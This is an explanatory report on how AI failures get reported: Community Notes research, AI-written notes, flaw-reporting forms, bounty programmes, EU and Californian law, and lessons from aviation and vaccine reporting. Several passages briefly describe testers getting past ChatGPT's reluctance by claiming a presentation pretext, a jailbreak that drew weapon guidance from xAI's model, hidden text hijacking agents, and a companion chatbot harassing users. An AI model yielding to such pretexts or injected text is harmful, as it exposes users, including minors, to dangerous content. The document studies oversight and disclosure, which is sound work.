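Volunteers choose what to rate, and they tend to avoid difficult claims. Wack and colleagues asked 382 people how hard it would be to check 2,250 posts about vaccines, all of which had a proposed corrective note. X eventually published a note on 9.3% of the posts rated easiest to check and 5.0% of those rated hardest. Contributors had proposed notes equally often for both groups, but the best note on the hardest posts received about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest.

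People also found hard-to-check posts more believable. Of the posts that were both hard to check and fairly believable, 4.6% had a published note, compared with 10.5% of the easy ones. The volunteers' limited effort therefore goes mostly to the falsehoods least likely to fool people.

Wack and colleagues did not observe raters deciding to skip a note, so laziness is their interpretation. Notes on hard claims also had slightly fewer links to sources, which may have put some raters off. Only two people judged how difficult each post was, and they often disagreed. Such noise usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. The result matters for AI feedback because subtle errors in legal or medical answers also take effort to check.

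Newer volunteers are also less likely to stay. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The system depends on a small core of volunteers. Since 2024, 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether newcomers are more likely to keep contributing if their first note is published. They compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold for publication with people whose first note scored just below it. Which side a note falls on is largely luck when it scores that close to the threshold, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. Publication seemed to raise the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to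 a rise of about 24. In May 2025, when a fault briefly stopped X from showing any notes, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so more than half evidently carried on without any visible result.

Some languages have hardly any volunteers. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025, when the system was already open worldwide. Five languages accounted for more than 90% of the notes. In 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, X had not published any. Hindi had only 391 notes and Urdu 111, though India is one of the countries with the most posts on X.

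For languages with somewhat more notes, too few ratings seem to explain most of the gap in publication rates, rather than an unfair formula. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this difference, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Changing the formula would therefore do little for a community that mainly lacks raters.

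The volunteers partly rely on professionals as well. Only 3.2% of the notes that Stewart and colleagues studied linked to a certified fact-checking organisation, but X published 12.7% of these, compared with 8.1% of the others. This may be because the professionals cover claims that are easier to settle. Still, if fact-checking organisations closed, volunteers would lose some of their most persuasive evidence. Meta has been one of the main funders of these organisations. After it announced in January 2025 that it would replace them with volunteers in the United States, 30% of the organisations in an industry survey expected to produce less and 8% thought they might shut down.

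### When readers ask for a note

Since July 2024, X users who are not contributors have been able to ask for a note on a post. This is useful field evidence about explanation requests, although the reader is asking about another person's claim and not about why a system produced an output. X's *Request a Note* sets out the rules of the pilot:

- Anyone with a verified phone number could make up to five requests a day. X might raise a person's limit if their requests led to helpful notes, or lower it if other people thought the posts didn't need one.
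- Contributors with a strong record of helpful notes saw an alert once a post had at least five requests and at least one for every 25,000 views. A post with a million views therefore needed 40.
- The alert lasted 24 hours, and contributors were free to ignore it.

Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, found that 1.7 million people had made 5.9 million requests for notes on about 2.4 million posts by May 2025. Only 6.3% of these posts received at least five requests. Nearly half of all requests went to the other posts, which had too few requests for contributors to see an alert.

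The researchers then studied 98,685 English-language posts that had at least five requests. Contributors proposed notes on 53.6% of them, but requests prompted only an estimated 12% of those notes, because contributors can find misleading posts without help. The notes that requests did prompt scored higher for helpfulness and divided raters less than other notes, partly because writers chose the more misleading posts among those readers had asked about. Writers were less likely to respond to requests about political posts.

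Requests therefore worked better for directing skilled people than for answering everyone who asked. X's rules could also suit a developer who counts explanation requests about an AI system. The alert threshold rises with a post's views, so popular posts don't set off an alert just because more people see them. Each user's request limit depends on whether other people found their earlier requests useful, which restrains careless users without excluding them.

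In a 2024 experiment cited by Wack and colleagues, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs found that people trusted notes explaining why a post was misleading more than simple warning labels. The explanation mattered more than any general trust in volunteers over experts. In the chatbot experiments, explanations also made people trust wrong answers. But readers have more reason to trust a published note than a chatbot's explanation of its own answer, because the note has already passed a check by people who often disagree.

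### Notes written by AI

X now lets AI programs propose notes too. Each of their notes must link to a source, and a program can write only one note per post. The programs began with posts that people had asked about, and the best performers can now choose from a wider range. For X's newer "collaborative notes", an AI drafts a note when someone requests one, and people then improve it through ratings and suggestions.

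AI programs have quickly taken over much of the note writing. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, a handful of them now produce most of the helpful notes, while human writers produce far fewer than at their earlier peaks. In a field test by Li and Bakker, which Arora and colleagues cite, notes by language models received more positive ratings than human notes on the same posts, and also scored higher among raters who had judged both.

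This doesn't establish that the AI notes were more accurate, because raters may prefer a note that reads well, and they tend to avoid claims that take effort to check. AI writers also can't solve the shortage of ratings, because each of their notes still needs approval from people on both sides, so more notes mean more work for raters. If a few programs write most of the notes, they may also repeat the same mistake across many posts. The jury theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes that errors are independent.

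Community Notes has thus become a direct test of crowdsourced oversight of AI. The public can see what the AI wrote, and X publishes a note only after many people have rated it and agreed on it. Unlike these raters, ChatGPT's users in April 2025 could not stop a particular answer from reaching another person, though their ratings affected training. However, human volunteers may lose interest if AI writes most of the notes. The system would then lose some of its future raters, since many people both write and rate notes.

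### What carries over to reports about AI systems

Bridging could help a developer handle complaints about fairness or values rather than facts. If users report that a chatbot's summary of the abortion debate is biased, a majority vote would mostly show which side has more users, but a developer could use bridging to look for a version that both sides consider fair. X's formula would be harder to apply to complaints about medical answers, because these may divide people by their trust in institutions, which a single left-right position does not capture well.

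Engineers who can reproduce a dangerous answer have no reason to wait for raters to agree. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose, one good report should be enough, and a rule that left 87% of reports waiting for more ratings would be reckless. Bridging is a demanding standard that suits X because a bad note would appear in public under somebody's name, whereas a developer's engineers can look into a report without publishing anything.

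Developers could also reuse notes on other platforms. Arora and colleagues found that 140 of 340 claims with helpful notes on X also appeared on Bluesky, another social network. Almost half of the 916 matching Bluesky posts were published after the note was available, so in principle they could have carried a correction from the start. An automatic matching system found 70.1% of the known matches, and 72.6% of the matches it picked out were correct.

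Similarly, engineers could use a confirmed report about a chatbot to find other conversations with the same fault, but someone would have to check the matches, since more than a quarter might be wrong. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a cautious version of this for social media, in which a note spreads to identical or nearly identical posts only if enough contributors agree.

A note also warns readers about only one post, and the person who wrote that post can publish the same claim again. A chatbot's developer can correct the model itself, which would help many more people than a note, but only if the verdict reaches someone with the authority to make the change.

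The greatest obstacle to using this system for chatbots is that their conversations are private, so an answer normally has one reader, whereas every contributor on X can see the same note. In the invented example, a single "helpful" rating from either camp would give a note the same 0.13 as a hundred from that camp. The formula also could not place the rater on the line unless that person had already rated things that other people had rated too.

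A developer could ask the user's permission to remove personal details and show the answer to other people. This should work for a wrong date or a slanted summary, but whether an answer is harmful often depends on those details. Advice to take ibuprofen for a headache is ordinary unless the user has said she is 30 weeks pregnant, and reviewers who don't see that fact would probably approve it.

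## Tests of the channels for reporting AI failures

People who report a chatbot's answer to the company behind it usually cannot see what happens to the report, whereas contributors to Community Notes can see what happens to a note. Outsiders learn about the reporting process from researchers who have compared reporting forms, campaigners who have sent test reports, and companies' legal disclosures. These sources provide a good deal of evidence about whether people can submit a report and whether anyone replies, but very little about whether the report led to a fix.

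### Finding the right form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. The table shows seven of them.

| Where the report goes | What it may concern | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
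| Anthropic's security form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| ATLAS, run by the non-profit MITRE | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
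| CISA, the American cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

Only these three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, and the lack of anonymity in the others could deter an employee who has seen a failure at work. Nine of the 12 offer a way to make a problem public, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

People reporting a problem first have to work out which channel handles it, and the rules are not always clear. Google recognises four kinds of attack that use deceptive prompts, but its bounty programme accepts only three, and complaints about content go elsewhere. Two OpenAI forms may cover the same problem. The databases also classify harms differently, so nobody can simply add up their counts to see how common a type of failure is.

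The length of a form is a compromise between people who file reports, who want few questions, and people who sort them, who want many answers. Even some long forms omit useful questions. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that to judge a flaw's urgency, they need to know whether it is already public, but only the CERT and Google forms include that question.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for ways to report a security problem to 264 companies that sell AI products, and found none at 36% of them. The share was 8% among companies that build AI models and 68% among sellers of data science and machine learning platforms. These platforms may be harder for outsiders to attack, which may partly explain the difference.

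### Sending one report to several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, so that one form could serve many recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and released the website in July 2026. A report goes through these stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the site stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
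2. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A hazard is a condition that may lead to an incident. The site then shows only the questions that fit.
3. The reporter names the AI system and describes the problem. Six answers are compulsory, and a reporter with more to say can fill in up to 30 fields. Researchers pointed out that flattery may look minor in one conversation and still do serious harm across a population, so people rate the severity for individuals and for society separately.
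4. The site turns the answers into a file that software can read and suggests who should get it. The reporter can simply download the file, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security bodies and databases.

Suppose a pharmacist notices that two companies' chatbots give the same wrong maximum dose for a child's medicine. Nobody has been harmed yet, and an attacker could not use the error, so she answers no to all three questions and files a hazard report. She selects both chatbots, and the site suggests both developers as recipients. Without FLARE-AI, she would have to find and fill in two forms, and a third to report the error to a public database. If a child had already been given the dose, she would answer yes to the first question, and the report would count as an incident.

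In their July announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe their reporting site as a demo that so far delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the reporter gets a list of suitable recipients and a file to send.

FLARE-AI has a working connection to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review each report that arrives from FLARE-AI and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw a standard reference number. This part of FLARE-AI comes closest to guaranteeing that a person will read a report, but the centre's experience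 is mainly with security, not with problems such as a chatbot that encourages delusions.

Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports on flaws they had already found, and the developers fixed problems such as confusing terms. These testers were experts, but the site is also meant for ordinary users. The developers have not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports, faster triage or more fixes.

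Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that reporting schemes may also have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious. When one submission can reach a dozen organisations, a mistaken report can waste time at all of them. Security researchers also warned that reports differing only slightly in wording could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that matches reports by meaning.

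### Reports that got no answer

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a test of OpenAI's reporting form. CCDH is the campaign group that had earlier studied unpublished notes on X. On September 16, 2025, its researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, using software that made them appear to be in Ireland. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. To get past the chatbot's reluctance, they sometimes claimed that the material was for a presentation.

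The next day they picked the 20 answers they considered most harmful and reported each one separately through OpenAI's form for EU users, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason each time. They then monitored the girl's email inbox for two weeks and found one email from OpenAI, which arrived on September 24. It did not identify the report it concerned, address the harmful answers or offer any next step.

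If each report had an independent one-in-four chance of a reply, a result this poor would occur only about 2% of the time. But the 20 reports were not independent. They came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint and meant its one email to cover them all. If so, OpenAI should have said so in the email.

The test also could not show whether OpenAI acted on the reports. Staff may have read all 20 and used them to adjust the model without replying, or they may have read none. CCDH could have learned more by asking the same questions again some weeks later, though a changed answer would not prove that the reports caused the change. CCDH campaigns against online harm and chose the material itself, and the reports covered only one kind of harm on one company's form. However, the test is simple enough for a neutral organisation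 to repeat with more accounts, more subjects and other chatbots.

Nobody seems to have published such a repeat by late 2026. The nearest later test concerned a different channel. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which can alert parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. The system flags dangerous conversations without relying on a distressed teenager to file a report. OpenAI employees then review them, and the company aims to notify the parent within an hour.

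The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, linked about a dozen ChatGPT test accounts to parents' accounts. Testers posing as teenagers then spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The parents' accounts received only a handful of alerts, according to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), but none according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

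OpenAI replied that alerts may not work until a few hours after a parent links an account, that most of the testing may have finished before then, and that a technical fault may also have delayed messages. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, so a bias against the company is less likely. But OpenAI's objection is reasonable, and the testers could settle it by linking the accounts a day in advance and repeating the tests.

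Experts have also failed to get a substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, an AI safety researcher, emailed the company then called xAI about a method that reliably defeated its model's safeguards, and attached redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, in an article that argues for a new reporting system, but he used the address the company gives for problems with its models.

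Some channels are not designed to send users a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button in Google's chatbot, which lets users mark an answer as offensive or unsafe, and found no acknowledgement and no way to track the complaint. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-down button can file a report by selecting "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. Someone who stops after pressing the button has left only a rating, but may believe they have reported a danger.

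People also complain in places that no safety team is required to monitor. Researchers at Drexel University examined more than 35,000 negative app-store reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, and found about 800 that described the chatbot sexually harassing users. The complaints dated back to 2017. These were only about 2% of the reviews, so someone reading a few dozen might have missed the pattern, but a search for words such as "harassment" or "inappropriate" would probably have found it. The reviews were public for years, so getting someone to read them and act was harder than collecting them.

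### What the official figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish figures on the complaints they receive about content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the company's 2025 figures, and several of its rules affect what readers can conclude from them.

OpenAI counts each notice under the category the user chose, even if reviewers decide that the content breaks a different rule and the company acts on that rule. The counts therefore show which kinds of harm users thought they had found. If reviewers find no violation, they close the report without further action, and the record looks the same whether they were right or wrong.

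For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI reports the median of its subcategories' median response times, without weighting them by the number of reports. The result can differ greatly from the typical response time. Suppose one subcategory has 10 reports and a median of 1 hour, another has 10 reports and a median of 2 hours, and a third has 980 reports and a median of 100 hours. The published figure for the category would be 2 hours, although the typical report took about 100.

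The figures also don't measure whether a chatbot has become safer. The DSA grew out of rules for services that host other people's posts, where the usual remedy is to remove the post or suspend its author. In its report for 2024, OpenAI lists similar actions, such as closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations and blocking a search result. None of these stops the model from giving the same dangerous answer to someone else. OpenAI tells users that a team concerned with model quality may review reported content and apply filters to stop ChatGPT relying on unreliable sources, but such filters would not correct a fault in the model itself.

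A more basic problem with figures from older platforms is that they can differ between official sources. Platforms must describe their moderation both in their own reports and in a public EU database, and the two should agree. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared them and found that X reported hundreds of thousands of actions prompted by users' notices, while the database contained none. Snapchat and LinkedIn had far more in the database than in their own reports, while Pinterest and YouTube had far fewer. Regulators would need to resolve such differences before using the numbers to compare companies.

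Independent auditors have also found problems with replies. The accounting firm KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audits of services under the DSA's strictest rules. Negative opinions were most common on the requirement to tell people promptly what the service had decided about their notice and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of the reports and approved it with comments in another 19%. OpenAI was not yet subject to these audits, but CCDH's experience with ChatGPT fits a wider pattern of services taking in notices more reliably than they answer them.

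### When somebody else decides the complaint

Appeals show that complaints can correct wrong decisions when someone outside the company reviews them. The DSA lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about social media. Between November 2024 and August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 fell within its scope. Most of these concerned Facebook, followed by Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

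Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Cases included unjustified account suspensions, health information that platforms had removed and hate speech that they had left up. Platforms use both software and people to moderate content, and the published rate does not separate decisions made by software from those made by people.

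The rate overstates how often the platforms were wrong, because the Centre also ruled for the user by default whenever a platform failed to send the disputed content. Suppose 76 of 100 decisions went to users, 40 of them by default. The Centre would then have examined 60 cases and disagreed with the platform in 36, or 60%. People also tend to appeal decisions they feel strongly about, so the platforms' error rate across all their decisions is probably much lower.

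Even so, unlike people who reported problems with ChatGPT, the users who complained got a ruling from a person with no stake in the original decision. The ruling is not binding, and it corrects only one decision at a time. If software wrongly removed 1,000 similar posts, 50 successful appeals would restore only 50 of them unless the platform used the rulings to find the fault.

This kind of appeal suits decisions made by AI, such as suspending an account, better than a chatbot's answers. Someone whose post is removed has an identifiable loss and a decision to challenge, while someone who receives bad advice has already read it and wants the system to stop giving it to others.

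### Paying people to report

Companies use bounty programmes to pay outsiders for some reports of flaws. Payment gives people a reason to collect evidence, and the payment rules let a company specify what it will act on.

At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, hundreds of volunteers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants received a document describing the model's purpose and had to support their reports with statistics. Longpre and colleagues note that an independent panel dealt with disputes.

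The statistics were necessary because a language model's answers vary, and a single bad one may not contradict the developer's claims. If the developer claims in the documentation that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a volunteer who tries 60 should see about three failures. If the claim were true, twelve or more failures would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000, so that result would be strong evidence that it is false. A panel drawn from OLMo's own safety programme paid volunteers who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. A successful report therefore corrected what the public was told about OLMo, which helps people avoid misusing the model but does not repair it.

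In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. Its main targets are ways for outsiders to trick agents (AI products that act on a user's behalf) into harmful actions, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around its account controls (OpenAI, 2026). The top reward is $7,500 for serious problems that the reporter can reproduce consistently and knows how to fix, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by then, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

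To qualify, an attack that uses hidden text to hijack a user's agent must work at least half the time. This makes triage easier, because an engineer who tries an attack ten times will almost certainly see it succeed if it works half the time, but has only a 40% chance if it works 5% of the time. But the rule excludes some real dangers. If hidden text on a popular web page hijacks one in ten visiting agents, 1,000 visits would harm about 100 users, yet the attack would not qualify.

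OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, unless the problem leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. OpenAI says it runs a separate, private programme for biological risks, and that it recently doubled the reward to $50,000 for a jailbreak that works across the programme's whole set of test questions.

Such exclusions are common. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI problems in their reporting policies. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of AI problem.

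| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Instructions hidden in text the model reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure answers | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The companies' most common reasons were that a problem had no clear security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Five said such problems were hard to reproduce, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix them directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay a security researcher for every false statement by a chatbot. Companies may accept the same complaints elsewhere, as Google does for abuse.

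But ordinary users are most likely to meet the problems at the bottom of the table. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned the safety of AI systems' output, while the companies concentrated on technical attacks. Reports about harmful content therefore tend to go to the channels where companies promise the least. Among policies that mention AI, 65% commit to a response time, and those policies mostly serve people who look for vulnerabilities.

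Secrecy is another drawback of paid reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and similar weapons bind participants to confidentiality, even after the company has fixed the problem. A tester who finds an attack that also works on a rival's model may not be allowed to warn the rival. Companies have good reason to keep an attack secret until they fix it, but that reason no longer applies afterwards. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking requires no confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

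### What the law required in late 2026

The laws relevant to user reports cover different situations, and none gives every chatbot user a right to have a failure fixed.

The DSA comes closest to requiring an answer. Under Article 16, a service that hosts content must let people report illegal material, confirm receipt, and tell them without undue delay what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Article 17 requires the service to give reasons to the person whose content it restricts. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* presents its form for illegal content as meeting Article 16. But Article 16 covers only illegal content, and much dangerous chatbot advice is not illegal. OpenAI may therefore have had no legal duty to answer some of CCDH's reports, even though it invited them.

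On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is not settled whether the same duties apply to ordinary chat. If they do, auditors could examine how OpenAI handles reports about answers that involve no search.

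The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Article 85 allows anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act to complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. The article does not guarantee a decision on the complaint. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects, such as a decision on a loan or a job. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The request goes to the bank or employer, so the system's developer learns of a problem only if the bank or employer passes it on.

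Under the Act's original timetable, both articles would apply from August 2, 2026. But Article 86 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay until as late as December 2027. Applicants may have little use for the right until those rules apply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public, as well as companies, report critical safety incidents involving the most powerful AI models. The definition of such an incident is too narrow to cover a dangerous medical answer given to one person. It covers events such as deaths or injuries caused by the loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

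A second Californian law, Adam's Law, was signed in September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. It concerns the channel that Common Sense Media tested, and sets requirements for chatbots on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Common Sense Media sponsored the law and OpenAI endorsed it.

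US federal law provides no general channel for reporting AI flaws. Knight reports that in June 2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for such reports and keep a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. A public database would let outsiders count how many people reported the same flaw and see whether it persisted, which they cannot do with OpenAI's form or its yearly figures.

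## Lessons from reporting systems for aircraft, vaccines and cars

American public bodies have collected voluntary safety reports from pilots, patients and drivers for decades. Their records show that reports are most likely to lead to a fix when someone trusted receives them, checks them against other evidence, and passes them to an organisation that can act.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

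In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an air traffic control instruction, began to descend and hit a mountain. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to the magazine of AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself. The objection is understandable because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began running the Aviation Safety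 Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding.

A pilot who reports a mistake to ASRS also gains some protection. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, the pilot has had no FAA violation in the previous five years, and the pilot can prove they filed the report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

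NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. They combine reports about the same event into one record, and may telephone the person who reported it to clarify details.
3. They return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of reporting, and destroy the original.
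4. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can correct it, such as an airport or the FAA.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, also without names.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another alert, the FAA said it would correct a chart that differed from the one its controllers used. NASA chose these examples as successes, so they don't show how often an alert leads to a change.

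Copying ASRS's design has not always worked. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted collector is evidently not enough. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute much of ASRS's success to its protections for reporters and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early.

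Pilots often report their own errors and need protection from punishment, while users who complain about a chatbot usually have no penalty to fear. An AI company employee who has seen a failure and worries about losing their job is more like the pilot.

### The rotavirus vaccine

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report a health problem that follows vaccination, whether or not the vaccine is likely to have caused it, and manufacturers and health workers must report certain events. Staff seek more information about serious cases, and an unusual pattern, called a signal, can lead to further studies. Most reported events turn out to have no connection with vaccination, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*.

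The system proved useful with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed the vaccine on August 31, 1998. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could have been due to chance, so the manufacturer listed the condition on the label and the agencies watched for it.

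VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination between December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. By July 7 there were 15 reports, and 12 of those infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

The count alone was not alarming. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from July 1999, estimates that doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. The weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 infant-years. At the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 cases would have occurred in those weeks by chance. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

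CDC knew, however, that doctors do not report every case. It later estimated that about half went unreported, which would put the true number nearer 22. CDC also had data from Minnesota and from the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. At Kaiser, the rate among infants vaccinated in the previous week was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Both figures were based on a handful of cases, and neither was conclusive. Because the three sources agreed, CDC advised doctors on July 16 to postpone vaccination while it investigated.

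Controlled studies then confirmed the link. One compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 similar infants who did not, and found that it was 37 times as likely three to seven days after the first dose. Another followed 463,277 children and found it 30 times as likely. The manufacturer recalled the vaccine in October 1999.

The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated, so the trials would have contained only one or two extra cases, too few to stand out. AI developers' own tests miss rare failures for the same reason.

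The rotavirus signal was unusually easy to find because the condition was distinctive and appeared within days. CDC notes that disorders with a slow or delayed onset are much harder to evaluate. Harm from a chatbot that gives a wrong dose should likewise be easier to detect than harm from one that gradually encourages a delusion.

### A signal that proved false

VAERS has also received reports that vaccines caused autism. According to doc.surf's *vaccine adverse event reporting system*, many came from personal-injury lawyers rather than the parents, doctors and nurses officials had expected. The number of reports grew partly because of litigation, so anyone who only counted them might have concluded that the evidence was growing. Large controlled studies have found no link between vaccines and autism.

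A reader of one such report would have had little reason to reject it, because it described a real child with a real diagnosis. Explaining the pattern required knowing who had sent the reports, which is an argument for having AI reporting forms record the reporter's role even when they omit the name. News coverage can have the same effect even when nobody organises the reporting, because people who have heard of a side effect are more likely to report whatever happens to them after a vaccination.

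### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug safety agencies often have to judge whether a problem is unusually common with one product without knowing how many people use that product. A standard test is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the problem's share of reports about that product with its share of reports about other products.

Suppose a developer has 200 reports about a new chatbot version, 30 of which concern invented legal cases. It also has 2,000 reports about its other versions, 60 of which concern invented legal cases. The calculation is:

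- new version: 30 / 200 = 0.15
- other versions: 60 / 2,000 = 0.03
- ratio: 0.15 / 0.03 = 5

Invented cases make up five times as large a share of complaints about the new version. At the earlier share of 3%, the developer would have expected about six reports instead of 30, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate further when the ratio of the two shares is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

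The ratio can be calculated without knowing the number of users because that number cancels out. Suppose 100,000 people use the new version, 30 report invented cases and 170 report something else, so invented cases make up 15% of reports. With a million users who behave the same way, the figures would be 300 and 1,700, and the share would still be 15%. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects all kinds of complaint equally.

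The ratio depends on how many other complaints there are, so it does not show that users of the new version are five times as likely to get an invented case. If the developer had also fixed half of the other faults, the 170 other reports might have fallen to 85. The ratio would then have risen to 8.7, even though invented cases were no more common.

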